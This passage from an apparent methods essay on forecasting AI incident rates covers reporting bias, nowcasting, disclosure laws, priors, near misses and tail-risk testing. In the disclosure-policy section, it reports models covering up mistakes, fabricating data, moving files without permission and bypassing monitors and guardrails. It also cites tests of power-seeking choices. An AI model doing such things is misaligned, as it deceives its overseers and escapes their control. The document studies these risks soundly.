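The self-harm case is classified as mitigating. The estimated number of relevant conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million, and the number with a harmful response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%. To allow for error, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. Their simulation gave a weight of 58.6% to mitigating, 9.8% to escalating and 31.6% to unclassifiable.

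The method behind these estimates matters more than the totals. The estimates start from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and apply that rate to all chatbots. The number of conversations is then multiplied by the share of undesired responses in OpenAI's evaluations, assumed to be roughly 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

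The number of conversations appears in both harm and exposure, so it largely cancels when harm is divided by exposure. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore mostly reflects OpenAI's measurements of its own models, averaged over the year. If competitors' chatbots improved more slowly, the overall fall was smaller. OpenAI also measured responses in "challenging" conversations, so the totals of 2.4 and 4 million may be too high if the models respond better in ordinary ones.

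Mengesha and colleagues' case on autonomous vehicles has better evidence of harm. US regulators recorded 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025 under a mandatory reporting order. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. They based the 2025 mileage on Waymo's announcements and an assumed Waymo share of all autonomous driving. For this share, they averaged two estimates, 49% and 68%. Using 49% gives a rate of about 4.4, and using 68% gives about 7.5. The rate fell in either case, but the fall could be anywhere from about 20% to 54%.

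They abstained on AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms and on deepfake scams. Attackers don't disclose how often they try, and most failed attempts go unreported, so exposure can't be usefully measured. An evaluator can do the same by scoring the forecast of reported incidents but not the forecast of risk.

Comparing two periods removes a reporting bias only if the bias is the same in both. In the hypothetical example, an analyst who treated reported incidents as total harm would see exposure grow 2.25-fold and harm grow 4.5-fold, and would classify the agents as escalating even though their safety never changed. The method also cannot detect anything that rises and falls again within a period.

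### From an incident to a database entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an incident must pass to enter a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, make a record, and pass it to a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. The probability r is the product of the chances of passing each stage, given that the incident passed the earlier ones. Raising the chance at every stage from 80% to 90% therefore roughly doubles r, from 26% to 53%.

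In the invented example, suppose the five stages other than disclosure have a combined chance of 80%, and the new rule raises the chance of disclosure from 50% to 100%. This raises r from 0.4 to 0.8. A second disclosure rule would then have no effect, because the remaining losses come from incidents that nobody detected or that the database missed. A forecaster who expected it to double the count again would overestimate the count.

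The last stages can also add incidents that don't exist. The OECD's monitor groups news articles within a rolling window of four days, so a later article about the same event can become a new entry. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for their self-harm question, they found eight matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general trends, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Raw matches grew almost tenfold and cases threefold, but the case counts are too small to show a trend.

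A source's coverage can change without any announcement. Verizon's yearly reports on data breaches pool investigations from many contributors. In two successive reports, confirmed breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 to 50, while breaches in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall to noise and a changing set of contributors, so they didn't use it as an estimate of harm.

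The same caution applies to the best-known incident totals. Stanford HAI's count of incidents from the AI Incident Database rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025. If the relevant use tripled, as the self-harm conversations did on the estimate above, reported incidents per unit of use fell by about half. That could be because systems became safer or because the press covered a smaller share of incidents. The OECD's much larger totals are ambiguous in the same way, and they also contain duplicates.

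An evaluator can estimate r directly by comparing two lists, a method epidemiologists call capture-recapture. Suppose the invented register contains nine incidents from the second half-year, and an insurer's private list contains five, four of which are also in the register. Then r is about 4/5, or 0.8, and the true total is about 9/0.8, or 11. With only five incidents to compare, a 95% interval for r runs from 0.28 to above 0.99.

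The method also requires that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Otherwise the overlap is too large and the estimate of r is too high. This would probably happen if we compared the AI Incident Database with the OECD's monitor, because both rely on news and probably share many sources. Confidential claims or records from a regulator would be more useful.

### Correcting for late reports

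A recent count misses incidents whose reports haven't arrived yet. Let F(d) be the share of eventually reported incidents that reach the source within d days. If F(90) is 0.6 in past records, a count taken 90 days after a group of incidents should include about 60% of those that will eventually be reported. Dividing the count by 0.6 gives an estimate of the final total. Epidemiologists call this kind of estimate a nowcast.

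In the fourth quarter of the invented example, 5.4 reports are expected, or 1.8 for each month's incidents. Suppose that by the end of December, 80% of the reports about October's incidents have arrived, 50% of those about November's and 10% of those about December's.

| Month of incident | Share reported so far | Reports so far | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | 0.8 | 2 | 2.5 |
| November | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
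| December | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| December, if one report has arrived | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

The corrected total for the quarter is 4.5 without a December report and 14.5 with one. The correction is right on average, but a month's corrected count has a variance of μ/F. For December that is 1.8/0.1, or 18, which gives a standard deviation of 4.2 around a mean of 1.8. In 84% of such quarters, no December report will have arrived yet, and the corrected count for the month will be zero. In the other 16% it will be at least 10.

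Adjusting the model for the reporting delay, instead of adjusting the data, gives a steadier estimate. If the monthly rate was constant over the quarter, the evaluator can estimate it by dividing the total number of reports by the sum of the shares, which is 1.4. Three reports give 2.1 incidents a month, or 6.4 for the quarter. Four give 2.9 a month, or 8.6 for the quarter. One early report therefore changes the quarterly estimate by about 2 incidents instead of 10. In the regression, the evaluator makes this adjustment by adding log F to the offset. Because the method assumes a constant rate, a real jump in December would take longer to detect.

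The evaluator has to estimate F from incidents old enough for nearly all their reports to have arrived. Among recent incidents, only those with short delays are visible yet, which makes reporting seem faster than it is. A new rule with a reporting deadline changes both F and r, so delays from before the rule may no longer apply. The correction brings the count up to λ × E × r, which still excludes incidents that are never reported.

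Reporting delays vary widely by type of incident. Abraham and colleagues found a mean delay of 170 days for autonomous vehicles. For deepfakes after 2021, the median was 1 day and the mean 17 days, and 97.7% of incidents were reported within four months. These delays probably run from the incident to a published article and exclude the further wait for a database entry.

Abraham and colleagues allow the correction to multiply deepfake counts for the most recent month by up to five, which would be right only if a fifth of that month's incidents were known. But with a median reporting delay of one day, about half or more should have been reported by the end of the month, so the factor should be around two at most. A forecaster who extended the corrected series could start from much too high a level.

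### Press reports against a mandatory record

California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report collisions within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues could therefore check a press-based count against a more complete one. They collected 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents, covered by 565 reports, from the AI Incident Database for July 2014 to February 2025. They then compared the monthly numbers from 2019 onward with California's collision reports.

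The two series had a correlation of 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Shifting the press series by two months to allow for delay raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

They also sorted each month into one of six phases of risk, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", once using the press-based series and once using the official one. The two phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible, was (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062. Full agreement would give a value of 1, so the press-based phases were a very poor guide to the official ones.

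Abraham and colleagues say in their preprint that the comparison covers 85 months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, cover only 74. The dates are more likely to be wrong, because the percentages fit 85 months. For example, 13 matching months out of 85 is 15.3%, and no whole number out of 74 gives that figure. They repeat the kappa of 0.062 in the abstract listed by the International Conference on Machine Learning, but don't give the number of months there.

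Changes in r don't explain all of the disagreement. The sources cover different events, since the database includes incidents outside California and some that were not collisions, such as allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software. The database's counts are also noisy because they are small, at most four incidents a month. If journalists had a constant one-in-ten chance of picking up each collision, and the variance of monthly collisions was three times their mean, the correlation would be only 0.5. The actual correlation of 0.123 is still well below that.

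Press reports can mislead about changes in risk, as they did after the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, when one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. In California's records, Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the press-based series, average risk was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, while exposure had collapsed and press attention had grown.

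Abraham and colleagues also divided the database's incidents by California's autonomous miles. From December 2020 to November 2024 there were 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly rate declined slightly, but a trend at least this strong would arise by chance about 27% of the time if the true rate were flat (p = 0.274). They interpret this as a sign that growing use, not worsening safety, explains the counts. The data are consistent with that interpretation but too sparse to establish it, and the incident count includes other states while the mileage covers only California.

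No official record exists for the 296 deepfake incidents in their data. They used a regression with the GitHub index as an offset and Google searches for "deepfake" as a proxy for media attention. After these adjustments, risk rose in March 2022 and stayed above its earlier level for 43 months. An increase of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more incidents, though this estimate was not statistically significant. Searches are also an awkward measure of r because serious incidents make people search, so adjusting for searches can remove part of the risk that the evaluator wants to measure.

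They propose expert judgment as the remedy. By reading the vehicle reports, they identified Waymo's arrival in California, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its exit in 2023, all of which changed exposure. This seems sensible, but the same people had analysed the official record, so the test wasn't blind.

### New disclosure policies and laws

A company can abruptly change r by changing its reporting policy. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI said it would report and investigate cases of misalignment, in which AI systems act against human intentions. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI has disclosed six cases, in which models covered up mistakes, made up data or moved files onto the open internet without permission. The magazine also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models bypassed monitors and guardrails. Most of these incidents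 are not public, and none of the nonpublic ones are known to have caused tangible harm.

If there were 20,000 such cases and the companies published 1% of them, the public would learn of 200, more than half the number of incidents the AI Incident Database recorded in 2025. Many would not meet a definition that requires harm or near harm, and those from internal tests involve a different kind of exposure from public use. But forecasters who count unauthorised actions should treat September 2026 as a possible break in the data. The commitment is also voluntary, so r could fall again.

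Legal reporting duties have firmer dates, though their effect depends on who receives the reports. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, as described by Sidhu and colleagues, providers of high-risk systems must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, a death within 10 days and other serious incidents within 15 days. Santoro expected the incident-reporting provisions to take effect in August 2026. The National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amending law moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The reporting duty applies to the same systems, so most of its effect will probably be delayed too.

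California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most categories of incident require actual harm. One covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but it excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adopts California's definition. An earlier version of the New York act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

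These laws may not raise r for a public database. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU's rules give authorities no mandate to publish the reports, and that the two state laws don't require public disclosure. When the duty to report begins, the count would jump for a question resolved by a regulator's own total, but may barely change for one resolved by press reports.

When a disclosure rule covers only some developers, the others can serve as a comparison. Suppose reported incidents per session double at the covered developers and stay constant at the others. Better reporting is the likely cause, because a general increase in danger would have affected both groups. The comparison fails if the covered developers also released riskier systems at that time, which is a real concern when a rule applies only to the most advanced models.

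### When the reporting probability is unknown

Often there is no second list, comparison group or official record, but the evaluator can still calculate the underlying rate for a range of plausible values of r. In the invented example, the reported rate doubles, so the underlying rate changed by a factor of 2 × r₁/r₂, where r₁ and r₂ are the reporting probabilities in the first and second half-years. If r₁ is between 0.3 and 0.5 and r₂ is between 0.6 and 0.9, that factor is between 0.67 and 1.67, so the evaluator can't tell whether the agents became safer or more dangerous.

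It also helps to state the break-even point. In this case, risk rose only if reporting less than doubled, and readers who know the industry can debate whether it did without following the rest of the calculation. The evaluator should fix the range before seeing the counts, since narrowing it slightly can make an inconclusive result conclusive. This approach often can't show which of two forecasters judged the risk better, even when their forecasts of the count are easy to rank.

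The other option is to count only severe incidents, which are harder to hide. Suppose one incident in ten is severe, and the disclosure rule raises the probability that these are reported from 0.9 to 0.95. Expected severe reports rise from 0.45 in the first half-year to 1.07 in the second, a factor of 2.4. Dividing by the growth in exposure leaves a spurious increase in risk of only 6%, compared with 100% when all incidents count. But the count of severe reports has a 22% chance of being zero for the whole year, and it would miss a change in the rate of minor incidents.

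This option also requires a reliable measure of severity. Abraham and colleagues used a field in the AI Incident Database that rates overall impact on national security. In that field, 33 of the 75 vehicle incidents were rated negligible, 39 minor, 3 substantial and none severe, even though people died in crashes in 2016 and 2018. Filtering for severe incidents with that field would have excluded those deaths.

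## Making a forecast for a rare incident and a baseline to judge it against

An evaluator who counts only severe incidents may find that none has happened yet. A forecaster still has to give a probability or an expected count for the next window, and a past count of zero isn't enough to produce one. The forecaster can draw on a prior belief about the rate, the trend in past counts, near misses, tests of the AI system, or expert judgement. The evaluator also needs a simple baseline forecast, because a score means little without a comparison.

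### Updating a prior rate

Suppose that in the first half-year of the invented example, nobody reported an agent disabling a hospital's computers. Agents ran 10 billion sessions in that time and will run 22.5 billion in the second half-year. Even at a reported rate of 0.3 per billion sessions, there would have been a 5% chance of no reports. A forecaster therefore can't rule out an expected count anywhere from close to zero to nearly 7 in the second half-year.

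The gamma-Poisson method combines the record with a prior, which is a distribution that describes what the forecaster believed about the rate beforehand. Write ρ for the reported rate, λ × r. A gamma prior has two parameters, a and b, and its density at ρ is proportional to ρ^(a−1) × e^(−bρ). Its mean is a/b. Under a Poisson distribution, the probability of n reports in exposure E is proportional to ρ^n × e^(−Eρ). Multiplying the two gives

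ρ^(a+n−1) × e^(−(b+E)ρ)

which is another gamma distribution, with parameters A = a + n and B = b + E. The prior therefore has the same effect as an earlier record of a incidents in b units of exposure.

To forecast the count in a future exposure E′, the forecaster averages the Poisson formula over this updated distribution. The result is a negative binomial distribution:

P(0) = (B / (B + E′))^A

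P(k + 1) = P(k) × (A + k)/(k + 1) × E′/(B + E′)

The forecast's mean is A × E′/B, and its variance is the mean multiplied by 1 + E′/B. The variance is larger than that of a Poisson distribution with the same mean because the forecaster doesn't know the rate exactly. The table applies four priors to the hospital example, where n is 0, E is 10 and E′ is 22.5.

| Prior | a | b | Expected reports | Chance of at least one |
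|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rate equally likely | 1 | 0 | 2.25 | 69% |
| Jeffreys prior, a common default | 0.5 | 0 | 1.13 | 45% |
| One per 100 billion sessions, held firmly | 1 | 100 | 0.20 | 17% |
| One per 100 billion sessions, held loosely | 0.1 | 10 | 0.11 | 7% |

All four forecasters saw the same record, but their forecasts range from 7% to 69%. The expected counts of the first two differ by a factor of two, even though both forecasters tried to assume as little as possible. This difference shrinks quickly as incidents occur. With two past reports, the same priors would give expected counts of 6.75 and 5.63, a gap of only 20%. When there are no past incidents, scoring the forecast mostly means scoring the prior, so the forecaster should publish a and b and explain where they came from. A reasonable source is the rate of a similar but more common incident, multiplied by the share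 of those incidents that are severe.

The method is also useful when there are a few incidents. In the main invented example, there were two reports in the first half-year. A forecaster who treats the resulting rate of 0.2 per billion as exact will use a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4.5 for the second half-year, which gives a 4% chance of nine or more reports. The Jeffreys prior raises that chance to 21%, mostly because it accounts for the uncertainty in a rate estimated from only two reports.

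Gamma-Poisson forecasts typically fail when the rate changes, because they give old and new exposure equal weight. The invented year had 2 reports before the disclosure rule and 9 after it. Dividing these 11 reports by the year's 32.5 billion sessions gives a rate of 0.34 per billion, although the current rate is 0.4. A forecaster who knows that the rule doubled reporting can fix this by counting each earlier session as half a session, which reduces the exposure to 27.5 billion and raises the rate to 0.4.

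### Extending the trend in past counts

When nobody knows the exposure, forecasters often extend the trend in the counts themselves. At a hackathon in late 2025, a team did this for the AI Incident Database with a Poisson regression on annual totals. In simplified form, the model is

log μ_t = α + β × t + γ × max(0, t − 2021)

The expected number of incidents grows by a factor of e^β each year until 2021 and by e^(β+γ) afterwards. The team gave recent years more weight and added a rule that prevents the forecast from falling. Their baseline multiplied the average of the last three years by the average recent growth rate.

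The model was tested by fitting it to the data before each of three years and forecasting that year's total. The baseline error for 2022 is inferred here from the reported average.

| Year | Recorded incidents | Model's forecast | Model's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | 7 | 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 29 | 21 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 11 | 55 |
| Average | | | 15.7 | 26.4 |

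The model has the smaller average error, but the baseline was closer in two of the three years. The exception was 2024, when a three-year average was bound to lag behind a fast rise. A fairer baseline for that year repeats the previous year's growth. Incidents rose by 52% from 2022 to 2023. Another 52% rise would have given 227 in 2024, an error of 12, which is about the same as the regression's.

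The team also reported that all three totals fell inside the model's 90% prediction intervals. This is very little evidence that the intervals are reliable, because the team had adjusted their width on the same three years. At a slightly narrower setting, the 2023 total fell outside its interval. Three years would be too few even without the adjustment. If the years are independent, three correct 90% intervals would all contain their totals 73% of the time, and three intervals that each had only a 50% chance of containing the total would all do so 12.5% of the time.

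The interval widths also seem inconsistent, because uncertainty should grow as the forecast date gets further away. The one-year-ahead intervals had an average relative width of 1.68, which would normally mean 168% of the forecast. The interval for 2030 runs from about 1,250 to 2,500, which is only 66% of the median forecast of 1,902. Either the team calculated the two widths differently, or the 2030 interval is much too narrow.

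The model's median forecast for 2025 was 302 incidents. Stanford HAI later counted 362, or 20% more, but the two figures come from different data. For 2024, the hackathon team had 215 incidents and Stanford HAI had 233, perhaps because the team could use only incidents that another project had labelled by type of risk. It is fairer to compare growth, which was 40% in the model's forecast and 55% in Stanford HAI's figures. Applying the predicted growth to Stanford HAI's 2024 count gives 327 incidents for 2025, about 10% below the 362 it counted.

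That error is fairly small, but the forecast used data from part of 2025, which the team scaled up to a full year. They had switched off this scaling in the tests on earlier years. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the ten months to October 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. The 2025 result therefore doesn't show how well the model forecasts a year that hasn't started.

The forecast for 2030 assumes that growth of about 44% a year continues. From the same starting point, growth of 35% would lead to about 1,350 incidents and growth of 55% to about 2,700. A trend in counts can't help a forecaster choose between these figures, because it combines use, reporting and risk in a single growth rate. The trend also depends on how much the editors work. The team noted that one person had compiled half of the reports in the database, so a change in that person's hours could change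 the trend.

### Working up from near misses

Near misses happen more often than incidents, so they can provide information when incidents are too few to count. To use them, the forecaster breaks the path to an incident into steps and multiplies the conditional probabilities. Suppose that agents in the invented example try to enter an outside organisation's systems 40 times per billion sessions. An access control fails to stop 5% of these attempts, and a human monitor fails to stop 25% of those that get past it. The underlying rate is then

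40 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.5 incidents per billion sessions

A fault tree extends this calculation to several paths. If an incident requires several failures to all occur, the forecaster multiplies their conditional probabilities. If any one of several paths is enough, the forecaster adds the paths' probabilities, which is accurate as long as each is small. If agents could also get in through stolen passwords at a rate of 0.1 per billion, the total would be 0.6 per billion.

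Breaking the path into steps doesn't help if all the numbers come from the same record. In the first quarter, with 4 billion sessions, the expected record is 160 attempts, 8 that get past the control and 2 incidents. Multiplying 160/4 by 8/160 and 2/8 gives 2/4, the number of incidents divided by the exposure. The method adds information only when the forecaster can estimate some steps from separate data. For example, the developer could stage 400 break-ins and find that the monitor misses 100. If the quarter then had 8 real break-ins and no incidents, the forecaster could still reasonably expect about 2 incidents per 4 billion sessions.

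The staged break-ins have to resemble the real ones. An agent skilled enough to get past the access control may also be good at hiding from the monitor. If the monitor misses 80% of these agents instead of 25%, the rate is 1.6 per billion, more than three times the estimate. A fault tree also leaves out any path that nobody thought of, which again makes the forecast too low.

For AI, the bigger obstacle is a lack of data. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk fields systematically record near misses, but that no widely adopted system does so for AI. The OECD's definition of an incident and the EU's definition of a serious incident both focus on harm that has happened, so reports based on them will mostly omit near misses. Companies have much better records of blocked attempts, but these counts, like their misuse figures, rise when detection improves.

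Researchers use the same multiplication to estimate the probability of rare outputs from a language model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) adapts a technique called multilevel splitting. It starts with a sample of the model's internal states, keeps those closest to producing the rare output, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. An event with a probability of one in a million can become six steps with a probability of one in ten each. In the ideal case, 1,000 samples per step would estimate the product to within about 23%. If all 6,000 samples were instead drawn at random, there would be a 99.4% chance that none contained the event.

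Parulekar and Liu tested this on models with one, two and four layers, for outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, their method beat the strongest existing one on two of the models and nearly tied with it on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. These models are tiny compared with commercial systems, so the results are more useful for choosing an estimator than for judging the risk of any product.

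### Extrapolating from tests to deployment

Developers can test a system before anyone uses it, so a forecaster can have data even when there is no record of incidents. The simplest forecast multiplies the share of failed tests by the expected number of queries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does this with 9,000 responses per model to 90 prompts, and notes that the result depends on how failure is defined. The method also needs some of the tests to fail. If all 9,000 responses were safe and came from independent queries, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 3,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. Over a billion queries, that would mean anywhere from zero to about 333,000 failures.

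Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of tests that produce no failures. A query that gets a safe answer today might get a harmful one if somebody asked it a million times. They call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, p, and use the highest values in the test to predict the highest values among many more queries. The method has four steps:

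1. Take m test queries and estimate p for each.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which is higher when p is higher.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score higher than ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives the score that about one query in n exceeds, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the logarithm of S becomes nearly linear far out in the tail.

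For example, suppose the line passes through a probability of 10^(−6) for the top 1% of test queries and 10^(−4) for the top 0.1%. As the queries become ten times rarer, the exponent's magnitude falls from 6 to 4, a factor of 2/3. Each further tenfold step shrinks it by the same factor, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst query in 10,000 would therefore have about a 0.2% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 100,000 about a 1.7% chance.

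Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models, with queries that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They also tested whether instructions from developers could lead a model to choose power-seeking or similar actions in multiple-choice questions. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test queries instead of a line to the top ten. The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

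| Forecast | Error with the top ten | Error with the log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, substances, from 1,000 tests | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, substances, from 1,000 tests | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of developer instructions that lead to misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The method clearly beats the log-normal, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. A forecaster who uses the method should therefore give a very wide range. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared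 with 72% for the log-normal.

That low share of underestimates may not hold outside the experiment. The test and deployment queries came from the same source, and the deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts labeled toxic in a dataset, and forecast the highest chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested.

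Schwarzer and Niekum divide the error into three parts. The first is noise in the top ten scores, which usually makes the forecast too high and may explain why Jones and colleagues had relatively few underestimates. The second is curvature, since a tail that isn't straight will rise above the line or fall below it. The third arises when deployment includes a rare kind of query that the test lacks, because a line fitted to the ordinary queries can't predict the results of the rare ones. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment set of 891 almost always contains at least one.

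Their solution is to retrain the AI model until the forecast becomes accurate. A version of this training that barely changed the model reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. Developers could use this method, but an outside forecaster has to take the model as it is.

Estimating p takes many samples when harmful answers are rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times more likely than the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/1,000 of an answer. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders don't have for most commercial systems.

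Angell and colleagues then used 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was an easy test. The set consisted of 309 questions with 25 rewordings each, so if they divided it at random, nearly every question had rewordings in both parts. The part they predicted was also little more than twice as large as the part they used to predict it.

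For one question about spreading xenophobia, a small change in wording raised the chance of a harmful answer from about one in 8 million to 28%. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also finds that estimates of rare failures vary substantially with the set of prompts. An estimate from tests therefore applies only to queries like those tested, and real users may ask different ones.

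Even a perfect forecast of harmful answers wouldn't be enough to forecast incidents, because tests of the model don't show how often people act on such answers or how many of the resulting incidents are recorded.

### Asking experts about small probabilities

Forecasts of catastrophes that have never happened have to rely mostly on judgement, and people find small probabilities hard to express. A forecaster who rounds to whole percentages cannot distinguish a one in 300 chance from a one in 3,000 chance.

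In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 172 questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Forecasting Research Institute, September 2025) gives the first accuracy results. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025.

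Both groups missed badly, though the experts gave the outcome 3.7 times the probability that the other group did. But a single surprise is weak evidence that people underestimate small probabilities in general. Someone who correctly gave a 2.3% chance to each of 172 unrelated events would see about four of them happen. This surprise also concerned AI progress, which was already rapid, and a forecaster could underestimate progress without underestimating the chance of accidents.

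The institute also aims to find better ways to ask forecasters for small probabilities. *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a forum comment on this goal, supports asking for comparisons and raises the idea of a "1-in-x" format. It also proposes giving more weight to forecasters who have shown that they handle small probabilities well. These ideas are sensible, but the comment does not test them.

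A forecaster could judge whether a fatal AI accident this year is more or less likely than an event whose frequency is known. An evaluator can also check whether the forecaster's answers are consistent. If the chance of an incident is 1% in each month and the months are independent, the chance for a year is about 11%. Someone who answers 1% for both the month and the year hasn't thought about one of them, and it is better to find this out before the forecast is final.

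How an evaluator combines experts' answers can matter more than how they ask the question. Suppose five experts give probabilities of 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.1% and the mean is 2.2%, about 22 times as high. Another common method converts the probabilities to odds, takes their geometric mean and converts the result back to a probability, which gives 0.26%.

The mean depends almost entirely on the expert who said 10%, which helps if that person knows something the others don't but is a serious weakness if they misread the question. The median stays the same however extreme the highest answer is. For a panel of people with similar information, the median or the geometric mean of odds seems safer, but an evaluator should choose the method before seeing the answers and publish the individual forecasts as well.

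The gamma-Poisson method can also use expert judgement. An expert who expects one incident per 100 billion sessions, and trusts this estimate as much as a real record of 100 billion sessions, should set a = 1 and b = 100. The forecast then changes by a known rule as incidents occur, instead of depending on how each expert reacts to the news.

### Baselines to fix before the window opens

A baseline should be simple enough that anyone can recalculate it, and the evaluator should publish it before the window opens. Three baselines suit the invented example. Each starts from the two reports in the first half-year and uses a Poisson distribution for the number of reports in the second half-year.

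| Baseline | Calculation | Expected reports | Chance of nine or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last window's count | 2 | 2 | 0.02% |
| Constant rate per exposure | 2/10 × 22.5 | 4.5 | 4% |
| Constant rate with the known reporting change | 2/10 × 22.5 × 2 | 9 | 54% |

A forecaster can beat the baseline of 2 just by noticing that people use agents more, and could beat the baseline of 4.5 by knowing about the disclosure rule. Only the baseline of 9 includes both changes, so a forecaster who consistently beat it would probably know something about risk. In the example, nobody can beat it on average, because the underlying rate never changes.

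The second and third baselines need a figure for future exposure. If the evaluator uses the actual 22.5 billion sessions, the baseline contains information that the forecasters didn't have. The evaluator can instead give everyone the same exposure forecast or fix a rule for the baseline, such as continuing the latest growth. Usage grew by half from the first quarter to the second. Continuing that growth gives 9 and 13.5 billion sessions for the next two quarters, which happens to match the actual total. If the rule held usage at the second quarter's level, exposure would be 12 billion sessions and the baseline would fall from 4.5 to 2.4.

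The third baseline also needs an estimate of how much the reporting change will matter. Forecasters may know the date of a disclosure rule without knowing its effect. If the evaluator expected the rule to increase reporting by 50% instead of doubling it, the baseline would be 6.75. Where estimates differ this much, evaluators can reasonably publish two versions and compare forecasters with both.

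All three baselines depend on how many reports happened to arrive in the first window. If there had been none in the first half-year, every baseline would be zero. A Poisson distribution with a mean of zero gives a single report zero probability, so any forecaster would look good by comparison after the first incident. The Jeffreys prior solves this by adding half an incident to the count. With no past reports, the three baselines would then be 0.5, 1.1 and 2.3, each with a negative binomial distribution, which has a wider spread than a Poisson with the same mean.

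For a public database with no measure of exposure, only the first baseline is available, perhaps with an allowance for growth. Such a baseline can be far off. The AI Incident Database added 108 incident numbers from November 2025 to January 2026, and Atherton (2026) reports 148, from 1471 to 1618, for May to July. The numbers in between imply 109 for February to April. The previous window's count would therefore have predicted 109 for May to July, and repeating the latest growth would have predicted 110, compared with the 148 reported.

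The actual figure was 39 above the first of these, nearly four times the typical Poisson variation of about 10. Atherton explains that some of the new records came from working through older reporting and collecting certain kinds of incident more systematically, including a cluster from Kosovo. An evaluator who forecasts new entries should therefore give the baseline a wider distribution than the Poisson, with a spread based on how much earlier batches varied.

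## Choosing a calendar window, a fixed-count window or a fixed-exposure window

The evaluator has to decide whether the window ends on a set date, at the k-th reported incident, or after a set amount of use. No published study appears to compare these choices for forecasts of AI incidents. Sidhu and colleagues call incident analysis in AI safety "nascent" and note that other safety-critical fields already have an established practice of forecasting incidents. Most of the useful evidence comes from doctors running clinical trials, engineers testing components and biologists counting blood cells, who have all had to choose a stopping rule.

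### From counts to waiting times

Let N(t) be the number of reports by time t, and let T_k be the time of the k-th report. In these symbols, the link between counts and waiting times described earlier is

P(T_k ≤ t) = P(N(t) ≥ k)

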